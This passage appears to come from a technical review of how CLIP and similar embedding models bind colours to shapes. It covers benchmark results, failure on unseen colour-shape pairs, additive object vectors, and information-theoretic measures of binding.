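Results on real photographs are harder to interpret because the wrong captions used in training often make no sense. For example, "a man with a red helmet" becomes a phrase about "a helmet man". The matrix could learn to give such captions low scores for every image, without comparing them with the picture. The SugarCrepe benchmark is a better test because its wrong captions are fluent. On its swapped captions, accuracy rose from 62% to 74% after training on COCO captions, and to 68% after training on CC3M captions. These gains are much smaller than those on the rendered scenes.

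The correction also lowered the text-derived classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, from 56% to 46% after training on COCO and to 51% after training on CC3M. The image vectors were unchanged, so a trained probe could still reach 75% on them.

A more serious limit is that the corrected model fails on pairs of colour and shape that never occur together in training. In the main CLEVR experiment, a brown cube could appear in both training and testing, next to different objects. Lewis and colleagues had instead excluded certain objects, such as brown cubes, from training altogether. On that split, the corrected model scored 1.29% and Lewis and colleagues' fully fine-tuned CLIP scored 0.25%. When every pair appeared in training, the corrected model reached 94.3%. Koishigarina and colleagues' example of this type of test has five captions to choose from, so guessing would score 20%. Scores so close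 to zero suggest that training taught both models to prefer familiar pairs. The matrix therefore recovers binding for pairs that appeared in training, but apparently does not learn a general rule for combining a colour with a shape.

### Sums of objects and new combinations

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) offer an explanation for this limit in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* They found that CLIP's vector for a scene with two objects is approximately the sum of one vector per object. Such sums accounted for 92% of the variance in text vectors and 83% in the image vectors of CLEVR scenes, if the object vectors could depend on position. They could also edit a scene's vector by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's, after which probes recognised the new contents of CLEVR scenes 98% of the time.

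If each object's vector were exactly a colour vector plus a shape vector, however, binding would be impossible. With $r$ and $b$ for red and blue, and $c$ and $s$ for cube and sphere, the two scenes would have the same vector:

$$(r+c)+(b+s) = (b+c)+(r+s)$$

No readout could distinguish them, however complex. The object vectors must therefore contain something that depends on the combination, such as a product. In the following example, red and cube count as 1, blue and sphere count as −1, and the third entry is the product of the first two:

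| Scene | First object | Second object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube, blue sphere | (1, 1, 1) | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Blue cube, red sphere | (−1, 1, −1) | (1, −1, −1) | (0, 0, −2) |

A linear probe can now separate the scenes using the third entry. If the text encoder stores the product in a different direction, image-text matching fails until a matrix aligns the two directions. That matrix would also work for new pairs if both encoders used the same rule.

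CLIP doesn't seem to use such a simple rule. Uselis and colleagues report that a small network could not learn to predict CLIP's object vectors from their attributes, and conclude that CLIP in effect memorises each combination. CLEVR has 24 pairs of colour and shape. If each encoder stores them as 24 separate entries, a matrix fitted to 23 of them may be wrong for the last, which would explain the near-zero scores on excluded pairs. In their small two-encoder models, trained from scratch, binding extended to new pairs once the training data covered enough combinations, and these models had learned product-like interactions. Separate encoders therefore don't rule out general binding, but success on synthetic scenes doesn't show how much data a model of natural images would need.

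In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) analyse an easier requirement, recognising each attribute separately in an unfamiliar combination. Three yes-or-no attributes give eight combinations, and a probe might train on only four or five of them. They require the probe to classify all eight correctly and to give the same probabilities if trained on another permitted selection. For linear probes trained by gradient descent on a logistic loss, they prove that the image vectors must then be sums of one vector per attribute. The change from "red" to "blue" must also be at right angles to the change from "cube" to "sphere".

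Real encoders only partly meet these conditions. In CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models, sums of attribute vectors explained 40% to 60% of the variance within the directions that the probes used, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Cosines between changes in different attributes averaged about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder. Models with more of this additive structure were more accurate on attribute combinations absent from the probes' training data, but this correlation doesn't show that the structure causes the better accuracy.

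The paper acknowledges that its analysis does not cover binding. An encoder could meet the paper's conditions perfectly for single objects and still confuse the two scenes with cubes and spheres if it just added the objects' vectors. The two requirements are still compatible. In the three-entry example, the first two entries make colour and shape easy to recognise separately, and the third stores the binding.

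### Binding that a linear probe misses

Linear probes can also underestimate how much binding a vector contains. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, therefore measure it in bits and compare several kinds of probe. Let $O$ be the list of objects in a scene, $F$ the list of features present anywhere in it, and $Z$ the representation. The binding information beyond what the features reveal is

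$$I(O;Z\mid F) = H(O\mid F) - H(O\mid Z,F)$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty. Suppose the only possible scenes are the red cube with the blue sphere and the blue cube with the red sphere, each equally likely. The features are always the same, so knowing them leaves one bit of uncertainty. If a probe always gives the correct scene a probability of 0.9, the remaining uncertainty is at most $-\log_2 0.9 = 0.15$ bits, and the representation contains at least 0.85 bits of binding information. A linear probe that always answers 0.5 would give a lower limit of zero for the same representation. The estimate thus depends on the type of probe, and a low value may only mean that the probe is too simple.

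In the vision transformers that Huang and colleagues tested, the class token contained less than half of the binding information in scenes with several objects. Most of that information was quadratic, so a readout has to multiply entries of the token's state together to recover it. A simple attention probe applied jointly to the patch tokens recovered almost all of the binding information.

The result from Huang and colleagues seems to conflict with the 95% to 99% accuracy that Koishigarina and colleagues got from linear probes on CLIP's image vectors, but the tasks are different. Koishigarina and colleagues probed for the colour of one known object in a scene with two, while Huang and colleagues measured information about every possible object, in scenes that could include occlusion and shared features. The drop to about 60% in crowded CLEVR scenes is consistent with this explanation, but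 it does not show whether the rest of the binding information was absent from CLIP's image vector or only hard to read linearly. If CLIP's patch tokens hold more binding information than its class token, matching cannot use the extra information, because it compares a text vector only with what attention has carried to the class token.
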